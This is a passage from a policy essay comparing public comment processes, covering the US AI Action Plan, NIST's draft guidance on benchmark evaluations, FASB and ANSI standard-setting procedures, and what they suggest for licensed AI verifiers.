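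The water permit is the best evidence of influence. Meta proposed a nationwide permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which an administration that wanted more data centres might not have thought of itself. However, Meta could have made the same suggestion in a meeting. The evidence that OpenAI influenced environmental review is weaker, because IFP found that organisations commonly recommended wider use of exemptions from it.

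Dinesh also credits Meta with the support for open models, on the grounds that no other top AI company discussed them. But IBM, which was outside Dinesh's group of companies, also argued for them at length. Dinesh presents the export control result as a limit on industry's influence, but Anthropic supported the position that won, and most of the 194 export control recommendations that IFP collected were to strengthen the controls or make them work better.

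The plan included the part of Anthropic's request on testing that burdened developers least. It supports both research on how to evaluate AI models and guidelines for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations, but IAPP found no clear rules for high-risk uses. One hostile commenter, a lawyer for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, wrote in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* that the plan was a "handout" to powerful technology companies, but accepted that some experts' messages from the comments had reached the White House, including on evaluation.

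The artists may have failed because officials ignored them, or because officials preferred to leave copyright to Congress and the courts, which would also explain why the plan omits the exemption the companies requested. That omission wasn't a victory for the artists, since President Trump argued in the speech announcing the plan that copyright enforcement shouldn't go so far that it inhibits innovation. Nearly 9,000 people had raised the subject, so if officials had been required to answer significant comments, the plan would have needed at least a paragraph on it.

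The plan's wording mattered, although the plan had no legal force. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, there had been progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations by the summer of 2026.

### A federal draft on how to test AI models

The Action Plan request included no draft text, so it can't show how commenters would handle a technical document. A better comparison comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

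On 30 January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. The public had 60 days to comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. Its main audience is technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including third-party evaluators, so a future verifier could easily base its methods on the draft. The verifier would presumably still have to set its own pass marks.

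CAISI invited comments on errors, unclear passages and missing practices, and asked when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. A nurses' union could have raised its point about hour-long conversations in response to that question, but only if it had noticed the request. CAISI encouraged "all stakeholders" to comment, though its examples were organisations that run evaluations and people who use the reports, such as business decision-makers and procurement specialists.

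Some outsiders did find the draft and comment on it. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a group of civil rights and civil society organisations, praised CAISI's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and suggested ways to expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented its researchers' recent findings about the reliability of AI agents. Both letters are dated 31 March, the last day of the comment period.

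The letters show that people without a product to sell will comment on a document about benchmarks, but they don't show whether CAISI changed anything as a result. That is very hard to find out because people emailed their comments and CAISI did not plan to publish them. Anyone could compare the January draft with a later version, but they wouldn't know who had asked for each change.

Suppose a later version tells evaluators to run every test several times, because an AI agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The Princeton researchers' comment might have prompted the change, but five developers could have made the same request in unpublished emails, or CAISI's staff could have already planned it. Keeping comments secret also stops commenters from answering each other. If a developer told CAISI that repeated tests were too expensive, the researchers had no chance to dispute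 the cost.

The emails may be subject to public disclosure, so a researcher could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, as Tran and colleagues did for 146 unpublished comments. It would be simpler for the agency to post them. NIST handled comments better on a broader standard for testing and evaluating AI. In 2025 it released an outline and asked for comments before writing the first draft. It put those submissions on the public record and offered to acknowledge significant contributions in the final product. Asking at the outline stage lets outsiders raise a missing subject before the staff have settled on a design.

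Even the unpublished emails gave the public a larger role than it had in the White House's own testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials completed the framework in August without disclosing its metrics.

The centre, now abbreviated CAISSI, opened another comment period in November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current name for AI. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using an AI model, which the biological-risk test with 60 novices was meant to measure. The hospital biosafety officers could therefore ask the centre to recommend that such tests also include people with a year or two of training.

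Commenters would be responding to voluntary NIST guidance. But if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary will have to take existing best practices into account when writing the licensing rule. A recommendation in the guidance could then become a minimum requirement for every verifier.

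## Comment on standards written by private bodies: accounting and product safety

Private organisations write many of the technical standards that American companies follow, and some have taken public comments for decades. Because they are private, these organisations are a better guide than federal agencies to what a verifier might do with the comments it receives.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules for how US companies report their profits, assets and debts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, normally rejects financial statements that depart from those rules. FASB adopts a standard by its own vote, whereas FINRA and NERC, the private bodies that write rules for stockbrokers and for the reliability of the power grid, need a federal agency's approval for theirs.

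### From exposure draft to standard

FASB has seven full-time members. The trustees of a private foundation appoint them for up to two five-year terms and restrict their investments and their ties to former employers. FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) set out how the board makes a standard:

1. The board may publish a discussion paper early in a project and take comments for at least 30 days.
2. It must publish an exposure draft, which contains the full text of the proposed standard and the reasons for it. If a member voted against the draft, it includes that member's objections.
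3. Anyone can send a comment letter. The board usually allows 60 days or more for a major change and about 25 for a narrow one. The letters go into a public file, and the board can also hold public hearings or roundtables.
4. The board discusses the issues in meetings that are generally open to the public.
5. A majority must approve the final standard by written ballot. The published version names the members who voted each way and prints the dissents.

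The final document also contains a "basis for conclusions", which should explain why the board accepted some alternatives and rejected others, and summarise the significant views from the letters and public forums. This resembles a federal agency's duty to answer significant comments, except that a commenter who gets a poor explanation generally can't take FASB to court. They can ask the board to re-examine the standard, and the board then considers whether it dealt with their argument properly.

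FASB's procedure is in some ways more open than the federal one. Agency staff usually decide in private how to respond to comments, and nobody has to publish a dissent. Suppose a verifier used FASB's rules for its medical chatbot test, and one of its seven board members agreed with the nurses' union that the test should include hour-long conversations. The union might still lose, but the verifier would have to publish that member's argument next to its own, where a hospital or licensing official could read both.

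### Who writes to the board

FASB's rules name investors and lenders as the primary users of company accounts and make their needs a primary consideration, but these users rarely send comment letters. Tandy and Wilburn (1992), in *Constituent Participation in Standard-Setting*, examined the 13,369 letters on FASB's first 100 standards and found that industry sent 58 per cent of them, while users of accounts sent 239, or 1.8 per cent. Academics also sent few.

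Companies mostly comment on standards that affect them directly. *An Empirical Analysis of the Petroleum Refining Industry's Participation* (Tandy and Wilburn, 1999) counted the letters that Fortune 500 industrial companies wrote about 173 FASB documents from 1973 to 1997. On average, 18 per cent of the oil companies wrote about each document, compared with 6 per cent of the others. When FASB proposed a standard on oil and gas accounting in 1977, 22 of the 33 oil companies wrote. The oil companies sent no letters about 28 of the documents, 19 of which concerned other industries.

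So even very large companies normally don't comment on proposed accounting standards. AI developers would probably comment on a verifier's drafts much more often than these companies commented on FASB's, because every draft would affect whether their own models pass.

The pattern is similar at the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), FASB's counterpart for much of the rest of the world. Georgiou (2010), in *The IASB standard-setting process*, cites a count in which users of accounts sent 30 of the 2,245 letters the board received between 2002 and the summer of 2005. Users also sent 34 of the 714 letters received by the committee that interprets the board's standards.

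Georgiou sent a questionnaire to 312 British investment management firms, and 69 replied. Fourteen had sent the IASB a comment letter since 2001. Another 17 had taken part only in other ways, such as through meetings or their trade association. Going through a trade association was the most common method, used by 23 firms. Counting letters therefore understates how much investors take part, although firms with an interest in the subject were probably more likely to return the questionnaire.

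Sixty-one per cent of the investment firms rated cost as an important or very important reason for not commenting on accounting standards, and 31 per cent rated lack of expertise that highly. In an earlier study of companies that prepare accounts, only 18 per cent rated cost that highly. Investment firms manage large sums of money and employ people who read accounts for a living. If they find it too expensive to comment on accounting standards, a parents' organisation will find it much harder to comment on an AI benchmark.

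The firms' use of trade associations fits Olson's view that most lobbying is a by-product of organisations that exist for other reasons. It also suggests that a verifier would hear from more nurses by contacting their union than by posting a draft for comment.

Language is another barrier. *Language Barriers and the IASB* (Disclosure Hub, 2023) describes a study that found the IASB received fewer letters from countries whose languages are further from English. The study also found some evidence that IASB staff were less likely to quote those letters in their summaries for the board. A verifier whose chatbot test covers Spanish-speaking students might face the same barrier with the students' parents.

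### Going out to find investors

FASB's chair, Richard Jones, acknowledged in Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Accounting Board to Investors* (2021) that "we don't get a lot of comment letters from investors." The board now seeks out investors. According to *FASB Releases 2025 Investor Outreach Report* (Bramwell, 2025), its staff had more than 400 contacts with investors in the year to June 2025, and FASB initiated nearly all of them.

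The board gives several reasons why investors don't write letters. They have little time and don't follow standard setting closely. They care more about what will appear in the accounts than about the wording of the standard, and a project can last longer than they expect to hold an investment. Many firms also don't let staff express a view publicly under the firm's name, so FASB reports what investors said without naming them.

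A verifier could learn a lot from this. School counsellors and nurses also have little time, and their employers may not want them to criticise a product the employer has bought. A 20-minute phone call would suit them better than a comment form.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check anonymous conversations. If a verifier says that "several counsellors" supported its threshold, nobody else can find out how many there were or what it asked them. FASB's rules also protect these conversations less than they protect letters. The basis for conclusions has to summarise the significant views from written comments and public forums, but the rule doesn't mention private calls.

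This gap may explain a complaint in *Early Warning System—or Echo Chamber?* (Lugo 2026). A senior accountant who had taken part in FASB's outreach said that participants give their views to the staff and then have to check the final standard to see whether their views had any effect. If they had none, participants are "never quite sure why". The accountant also complained that the board appoints the same people to several of its advisory groups, and that the four largest audit firms have seats on almost all of these groups.

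Lugo's other source, a user of accounts, thought the board hears far more from opponents of change than from investors. Both sources were anonymous, and two people can't show how common these experiences are. But although they disagreed about a lot, neither could tell whether the board acted on what its advisers said.

### What moves the final standard

FASB sometimes changes a draft in response to comment letters. In December 2003 it proposed changes to how companies calculate earnings per share. The project manager told Accounting Today (*FASB issues new, revamped draft on earnings per share*) that letters had alerted the staff to an unintended consequence. The board revised the draft and, because the change was substantive, took comments again. This is good evidence that the letters influenced the board, since the staff said they hadn't noticed the problem themselves.

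Most cases are less clear. Yen et al. compared the letters on one exposure draft with the changes in the final standard. FASB seemed to respond to certain positions, but the comparison couldn't show that the letters caused the changes. Schultz and Hollister's *Lobbying FASB On Accounting For Investments* describes a standard that came out of a compromise and lets companies keep some bonds on their books at cost but makes them value others at market prices.

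The most common arguments in the letters that Yen et al. read were about the people who read accounts. Companies speculated about how a change would affect investors' view of their results and risk. Since investors rarely write, the board mostly learns about their interests from the companies they invest in. Developers could similarly make claims to a verifier about their users' interests, for example by arguing that a stricter limit on dangerous answers would leave lonely teenagers with nobody to talk to. The argument might be right, but the verifier should hear it from someone who works with teenagers.

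Companies' comment letters can also be a poor guide to what a standard will cost them, as they were for FASB's standard on leases. In its review of that standard, FASB admitted that it hadn't fully weighed the cost of implementing it, partly because many companies had said they expected to use their existing systems. Many then had to search for old contracts and build new systems. Lugo's investor-side source didn't believe the costs had come as a surprise, and recalled companies predicting catastrophe early in the project.

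When comment letters don't change a standard, companies can turn to politicians. FASB went ahead with its 1977 oil and gas draft, which required a single method of accounting for drilling costs. The SEC declined to enforce the standard the following year, and FASB suspended most of it. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered many companies' reported profits. The Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against the idea, and in 1995 the board settled for disclosure in a note to the financial statements. It required the expense in 2004, after a series of accounting scandals.

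In both disputes, the board gave way to people with power over it, even though it had a public draft, many comment letters and its own reasons. That isn't necessarily bad, since Congress, unlike FASB, is elected. But it gives another advantage to the side that can afford to keep contesting a standard after the comment period. A developer that disliked a verifier's threshold could similarly appeal to the licensing official or to Congress.

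Investors have had more success in influencing what FASB works on. In *Accounting Standard Setting in a Rapidly Evolving Business Environment*, the SEC's chief accountant, Munter (2023), wrote that the board reordered its agenda after a 2021 consultation, largely around the priorities of investors and others who responded. FASB also credits investors with influencing new disclosures about supplier finance and companies' business segments, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB details investor outreach efforts*, though this is the board's own account and deserves some caution. Still, people can say what they would like to know more easily than they can redraft a standard, and a verifier could ask parents which harms it should test for next.

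### Who sits on the board

The people who write a draft may matter more than the comment letters about it. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) studied 149 exposure drafts from 1973 to 2007 and the careers of the 39 FASB members who served in that time. They used 908 letters from the largest audit firms to judge whether each draft would make accounts more "relevant" (more useful for valuing a company) and whether it would make them more "reliable".

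When more of the board's members came from investment banking or investment management, the board tended to propose standards that auditors thought would increase relevance and reduce reliability. This was partly because these members favoured current market values over historical cost. The result held with any one person left out of the analysis. It covers drafts written before public comment, though companies may already have lobbied the board.

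Allen and Ramanna offer two explanations. Members may act on beliefs they formed in their earlier careers, or the financial industry may have become powerful enough to get its own people appointed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters little to a commenter. Either way, the board's composition affects the draft before anyone can comment on it.

A verifier will probably hire many of its testers from AI companies, because most people with the right experience work there. These testers may be honest and still share their former colleagues' idea of a reasonable test. The hospital biosafety officers might therefore achieve more by getting one of their members onto the design team than by sending five good letters. The British investment firms seem to agree, since when Georgiou asked them to rate ways of lobbying, the one most of them considered effective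 was having an employee on an IASB working group.

### Answering every objector

Standards for products and workplaces often come from a different system. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) usually leaves the writing to organisations it accredits, and approves their work as American National Standards if they followed its procedure. ANSI (2025) sets out the requirements, and ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that they remain in force unchanged.

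A committee called the consensus body votes on each standard. For safety standards, usually no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats. The organisation must announce the draft publicly and take comments. It must then try to resolve every objection that relates to the proposal, and tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. If it can't resolve an objection, it must tell the objector how to appeal, and show the objection to the committee so that members can change their votes. Any substantive change to the draft must go out for comment again.

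Suppose a committee of this kind is writing the medical chatbot test. Of its twelve members, four come from developers, four come from hospitals that buy chatbots, and four are researchers and insurers. The nurses' union, which isn't a member, objects that the test leaves out long conversations. The committee's staff reply that such conversations are expensive to score, but the union isn't satisfied. All twelve members then see the objection and the reply before the vote becomes final.

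ANSI's example of a voting rule requires approval from two-thirds of those voting, or eight of the twelve. The union can therefore block the draft if it persuades five members. The developers' four votes alone are too few to adopt the draft or block it. This gives the union a real chance, and a better one than in a federal rulemaking, where officials decide alone.

If the union still loses, it can appeal on procedural grounds, or on other grounds if the organisation chooses to hear them. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process*, which describes the development of laser safety standards, explains that ANSI approves only the process behind a standard, not its content. The union could win an appeal by showing that the committee never considered its objection, but not by showing that the committee was wrong.

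Even so, this is the best case for comment on private standards. A federal agency can answer a thousand commenters in one paragraph of a preamble and ignore comments that no court would consider significant. Under ANSI's procedure, a nurse who sends a two-sentence objection to the draft is entitled to an individual answer with reasons.

The rule would be harder to follow after a mass comment campaign. If 60,000 parents objected to a school chatbot standard, the organisation would have to reply to each of them. But ANSI accepts electronic replies, so it could send one email to everyone who had made the same point.

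### Where consumers fit in

ANSI requires organisations to seek the views of users and forbids undue financial barriers to participation, but it doesn't guarantee that consumers will be represented. An organisation must consider at least three interest categories: producers, users and general interest. It may add others from a list that includes "consumer" and "directly affected public".

A user can also be a business. In the example above, the hospitals count as users because they buy the chatbots, so the committee is balanced even with no patients on it. Hospitals share some of their patients' interests, since they don't want to be sued. But they also want a cheap product soon, and a patient might prefer to wait for a safer one.

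ANSI also says that user participants should have the requisite technical knowledge whenever possible, though others may take part. Nobody has to test whether one group dominates a committee unless an interested party complains in writing. The protection therefore depends on someone being there to notice, and it is weak when the missing group is the one that would complain.

The accounting evidence suggests that few consumers would comment without being asked. Investors have had the right to comment on accounting standards for 50 years, and they have far more money at stake in those standards than most consumers have in any one product.

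### Paying to read the standard

Someone who wants to comment on a standard also has to read it, and many private bodies sell their standards to fund their work. Governments often make a standard law by naming it in a statute or regulation without printing its text, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. People may then have to buy the standard to read rules they must obey.

The price of one standard might not stop a company, but costs add up for a volunteer group. Suppose a verifier's draft relies on five standards that cost $80 each, and 15 parents and counsellors want to comment on it together. If each of them needs a licensed copy of every standard, the group has to spend $6,000 before it starts writing. It could buy one set for $400, but most members would then have to rely on someone else's explanation of the standards.

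Courts have recently made it easier to read standards that are already law. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a non-profit that funds itself by selling and licensing its standards, sued UpCodes, a company that posts building codes that anyone with a free account can read. The dispute included ten ASTM standards incorporated into the 2018 edition of a widely used building code, which Philadelphia and other places had adopted as law.

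In April 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to make UpCodes take the standards down while the case continues. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because it was giving people access to the law. The D.C. Circuit had already ruled for a non-profit that posts such standards, as the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* notes. The Third Circuit's decision extends similar reasoning to a business, at least provisionally.

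Copyright owners strongly disagree. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court misapplied a recent Supreme Court decision and relied too much on the company's stated purpose. The court left open whether free copies might cost ASTM so much money that it would write fewer standards or update them less often, which could leave the public less safe. Nobody had shown the court how much of ASTM's revenue comes from standards that are also law.

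The ruling helps commenters less than it might seem to, because free access tends to come after the people who paid have finished commenting. UpCodes posts only standards that governments have incorporated, and by April 2026 ASTM had updated nine of the ten in dispute. A person could read the old version for free, but would need the current one to comment on the next.

It might not help with AI verifiers. If a licensing rule named a private benchmark standard as a minimum requirement, the same reasoning could allow anyone to post that standard. But a threshold in one verifier's plan is a condition of that verifier's licence, and a court might not treat it as law that the public needs to read. Fair use also doesn't help people who have no copy to post, and neither the federal bill nor California's law requires anyone to publish the plan.

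### How verifiers would differ

| | FASB | ANSI-accredited organisation | AI verifier under the federal bill or California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival standards on the same subject | None for US public companies | Possible, but it must try to resolve conflicts | Likely, since each applicant proposes its own |
| Comment on changes | Yes, for about 25 days even on narrow ones | Yes, on every substantive change | Not required |
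| Reasons for rejecting a comment | In a published basis for conclusions | In writing to each objector | Not required |
| Main source of money | A fee on public companies | Often sales of standards | Probably the developers it assesses |

FASB has no rival, so an investor who persuades it changes the accounts of every listed company, whereas a commenter who persuades one of five verifiers may only send developers to the other four. ANSI partly addresses this problem by letting people object at the start of a project that a proposed standard duplicates or conflicts with an existing one. The organisation proposing it must then meet the objector and other interested groups to discuss whether the new standard is needed. A licensing official could similarly require verifiers to jointly draft the parts of their tests that overlap, such as how long a conversation should be, and let them compete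 on the rest.

AI tests will also need to change much faster than accounting standards, but public comment would still be possible. A verifier that revised its test four times a year, with a 25-day comment period each time, would have a draft open for 100 days a year and could keep testing with the old version in the meantime. The greater burden would fall on commenters. Five such verifiers would publish 20 drafts a year. If an expert needed three days to check each one, at $1,500 a day, the nurses' union would spend $90,000 a year to review them all.

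ANSI allows continuous maintenance, in which a standard is always open for comment. This would suit these tests better, because the union could comment when it learned something, for example after a patient received dangerous advice, without waiting for a draft. The verifier would still need to publish a short list of changes with each revision, so that the union could see whether a point it had won was still in the tests.

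Giving reasons would be a fairly small burden for a verifier. FASB and the organisations ANSI accredits both do it without a court compelling them. According to FASB's own rules, people accept its conclusions more readily when it shows that it considered their comments carefully. FASB and the accredited organisations also have to satisfy outside bodies, because the SEC could stop recognising FASB's standards and ANSI could withdraw an organisation's accreditation. A verifier mainly needs to be accepted by its clients and by the official who licenses it, so it will probably explain itself to nurses only if that official requires it to.

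The difference in funding is harder to fix. Since 2002, federal law has made public companies pay a fee that supports FASB, so a company that dislikes a standard can't stop paying or move to a more lenient board. FASB was still vulnerable to Congress, but not to losing a customer. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from each of five developers, and agrees with the nurses that its test should be stricter. If one developer leaves over the change, the verifier loses a fifth of its income. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensing rule would cover how verifiers are funded, so the public could at least ask for a common fee that developers pay whichever verifier they use.
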